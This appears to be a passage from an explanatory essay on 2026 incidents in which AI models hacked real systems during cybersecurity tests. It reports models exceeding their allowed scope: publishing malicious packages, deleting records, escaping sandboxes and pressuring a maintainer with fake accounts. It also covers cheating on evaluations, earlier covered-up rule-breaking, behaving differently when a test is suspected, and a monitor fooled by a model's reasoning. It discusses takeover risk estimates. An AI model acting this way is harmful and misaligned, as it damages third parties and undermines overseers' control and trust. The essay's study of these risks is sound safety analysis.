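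The harm was real but limited. Opus 4.7 mistook a company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's live database. The library removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. The other two models, an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6, got into systems unrelated to their tests.

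Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as mistakes in the set-up, partly because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only about 1 per cent of the time.

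The researchers also replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. In about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, the model then said its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before (45 per cent). It dropped the plan only when it received an explicit message that the target was live, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays. Going ahead despite the clearer signs was reckless, much as it would be for a demolition crew to hear voices in a building and carry on because the plans showed it as empty.

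Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done, worked with other models or had any goal beyond finishing the test. The failures were less alarming than deliberate deception, but still not easy to catch. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The system flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

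A search of roughly 481 million records of model activity found no other incident as serious. However, an initial scan flagged only 9.2 million of those records for possible signs of internet access, so a rate of "four in 481 million" would greatly understate how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity.

A similar incident happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm.

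Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, compared with one of the other 79. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

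### Do stronger models misbehave more often?

Evidence from later models casts doubt on the idea that misbehaviour grows with capability, though these incidents might suggest it because Mythos 5 was one of the most capable models of its time. Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and tested eight models in them. It also tested whether models would try to leave a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should stop them from affecting anything outside it.

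| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking test | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the table, yet it took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5 and never tried to leave the sandbox. In Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model, tried to leave more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try. The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the program that ran the hacking test tried to provoke bad behaviour.

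Training seems to explain these differences better than capability does. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with exercises in which the right response to an impossible task was to give up, and one trained without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake and probably helped to make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

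Another experiment comes closer to holding capability fixed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. Anthropic later simulated parts of that incident. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit loopholes did so in 38 per cent of runs. The two versions of Opus 4.8 presumably had similar abilities, so the difference must come mostly from their training.

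Studies of other companies' models have had similar results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it breaks a test's rules or goes outside the test's scope to reach the goal. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not try more often. AISI warns that the consequences could get worse even at the same rate, because a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage or are harder to detect.

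The newest results are also encouraging. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's controlled tests, Mythos 5.2 was better at finding software flaws but less likely to leave its sandbox. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks whose results people can check.

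### Behaving well because it might be a test

These improvements may not carry over to real use if the models suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment evaluation.

Anthropic has also looked inside its models for suspicion that they are being tested, including suspicion they do not express in words. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being in a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the models'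 behaviour, or even in which direction.

A model that thinks someone is grading it may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated hacking tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake.

A low average rate of misbehaviour in a test cannot rule out the first possibility. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 2 per cent of those, but misbehaves in 30 per cent of the runs in which it suspects nothing. Its overall rate in the test would be 3.1 per cent, but its rate in real use would be 30 per cent if it never suspected a test there. The numbers are invented, and AISI's 96 per cent does not come from the sandbox test.

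According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. Experiments with extra training exercises make it likely that training explains part of the improvement, but how much is unknown.

### Erratic failures and determined ones

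Stronger models might also fail in a different way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be divided into bias, the consistent part, as when it gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance, the inconsistent part, as when it gives a different answer each time. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

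Researchers tested models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the task. In one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest, though the trend on hard questions was noisy.

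A model can have a higher share of variance and still be less erratic overall. For example, a small model with an error of 10, of which 4 is variance, has an incoherence of 40 per cent. A larger model with an error of 5, of which 3 is variance, has an incoherence of 60 per cent, although it has less of both kinds of error. In the study, larger models made fewer errors, even on the hardest questions.

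Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a harmful goal. This would change how catastrophes happen but not necessarily make them smaller, since Chernobyl was an industrial accident too. They also found that combining several attempts makes a model's answers more consistent, which helps with an exam question but not with an action that nobody can undo.

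Their measure also has the odd result that rarer failures count as more incoherent. Suppose a model should never take some harmful action but takes it in a share p of runs. If we count the action as 1 and restraint as 0, the error is p, bias² is p² and variance is p × (1 − p), so incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, is 1 − p. If we treat AISI's 43 runs as repeats of one task, Mythos 5's failures there were about 79 per cent incoherent. In Anthropic's simulation, where it took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, its failures were 18 per cent incoherent.

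Any rare failure therefore counts as incoherent, even if the model persists once it starts. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Mythos 5 pursued the same task through nearly 1,900 actions. A model can be unpredictable from one run to the next and still be very persistent within a run, and the persistence probably matters more to the people the model harms.

The models in this study were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so its results may not hold for them.

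### Fewer failures, higher stakes

A model can fail less often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. Anthropic faced this possibility in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model according to its *System Card* (2026). According to *Overview*, an online summary of the *System Card*, Anthropic argued that the model's greater ability made the consequences more severe on the rare occasions when it misbehaved.

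The test results show both changes. *Section 4a* of the summary reports that when instructions discouraged cheating on computer-use tasks, Mythos Preview cheated 3.8 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 cheated 31.6 per cent. But in a test of attacks on the Firefox web browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 84 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15.2 per cent. The first test measures how often a model breaks rules, and the second measures what it could do if it broke them or if a criminal used it.

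The four break-ins involved no concealment, but earlier versions of Mythos Preview had deliberately covered up broken rules, as well as escaping sandboxes and stealing login details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, but saw the most worrying behaviour only afterwards. Short tests may miss failures that develop over long tasks.

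More use can cancel out a lower failure rate. Suppose an older model fails in 40 per cent of its tasks and a newer one in 4 per cent. The older model would fail about 400 times in 1,000 tasks. If people trusted the newer model enough to give it 10,000 tasks, it would also fail about 400 times. If each of its failures did twice as much damage, the newer model would cause twice as much total harm as the older one.

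Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect more risk. One is that as AI systems become more useful, people will give them more work and access and check less of what they do. Another is that a stronger system is better at causing damage, for example by quietly sabotaging security or escaping its developer's control. This means more raw damage in the earlier formula for harm.

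The remaining reason concerns how often models go wrong. Redwood Research expects that the more reasoning a system can do in a form people cannot read, the more likely it will be to deceive and work against its developers without being caught. Models already in use show little sign of this. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. But AISI finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so such monitoring results may become less reliable.

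Redwood Research also roughly guesses that, if developers take no special precautions against hidden misalignment, AI systems that make AI research three times as fast would be about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of an AI takeover. Its guess is 5 per cent for systems that make research ten times as fast, and 25 per cent for those that can only just automate it completely. Precautions would have to remove 99 per cent of the risk from fully automated research to reduce it to 0.25 per cent. METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research and development, so the 25 per cent guess probably does not apply to it yet.

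### Using the same abilities for defence

The abilities that made Mythos Preview dangerous also made it useful for defence. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before similar models became widely available. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic provided $100 million worth of access and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

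Firefox is the clearest success. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla, the browser's maker, used Mythos Preview to ship 271 additional fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average. The page promotes Anthropic's products, and the figure measures fixes, not attacks prevented. Still, once Mozilla repairs a real flaw, attackers can no longer use it against people who install the update.

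It is less clear that AI has helped defenders as much as it could help attackers. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

After a flaw is found, people must also check it and fix it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* advises companies to treat the model's findings as leads for experts to check. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that record numbers of reported flaws could exhaust the people who must sort and repair them. If AI finds 1,000 flaws a month but a team can fix only 300, finding another 1,000 does not make its software safer that month unless it helps the team choose which to fix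 first.

Attackers may not need the strongest models. They could combine automated tools with cheap, weaker models and still succeed against victims who had not taken ordinary precautions. One way to protect more people without also helping attackers is to share a model's results instead of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a plan to do this by giving users specific outputs, such as a fix for a flaw.

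Repairs can also do harm. If a company rushes to install one, a mistake in it could shut down the system it was meant to protect. As with the evacuation of Fukushima, we have to compare the harm from the response with the harm that would have occurred without it. A brief outage may be worth accepting to fix a serious flaw, but a hospital that installs an untested repair could put patients at risk.

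### Why no disaster has tested the Getting Worse premise

The break-ins exposed data and destroyed records, but Anthropic reports no deaths or injuries from them. AI has not yet had its first failure by Cappelen and colleagues' threshold of 10,000 deaths.

The test results also mostly measure how often models fail, while Getting Worse concerns severity. If newer models fail less often, the first disaster may come later or never happen, but a lower failure rate doesn't show how much harm a disaster would do.

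That would require comparing the harm done by failures of weaker and stronger models. The four break-ins are too few for such a comparison, and their outcomes depended too much on luck. Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, while the more capable Mythos 5 happened to reach mainly security firms that were looking for malicious packages. The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, but it stopped after identifying its target as real. That may also have been luck, because it continued in most of the replays.

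The incidents also provide little evidence of how much harm would get past safeguards, because the most relevant safeguards were switched off. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. This is good evidence that safeguards can stop known kinds of failure, but weaker evidence that they would stop a future system that might look for gaps in them.

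Even a catastrophe would not fully settle the question, because it would show only how much harm one system did at one level of power. We would still have to estimate what would have happened if a weaker system had failed earlier or a stronger one later.
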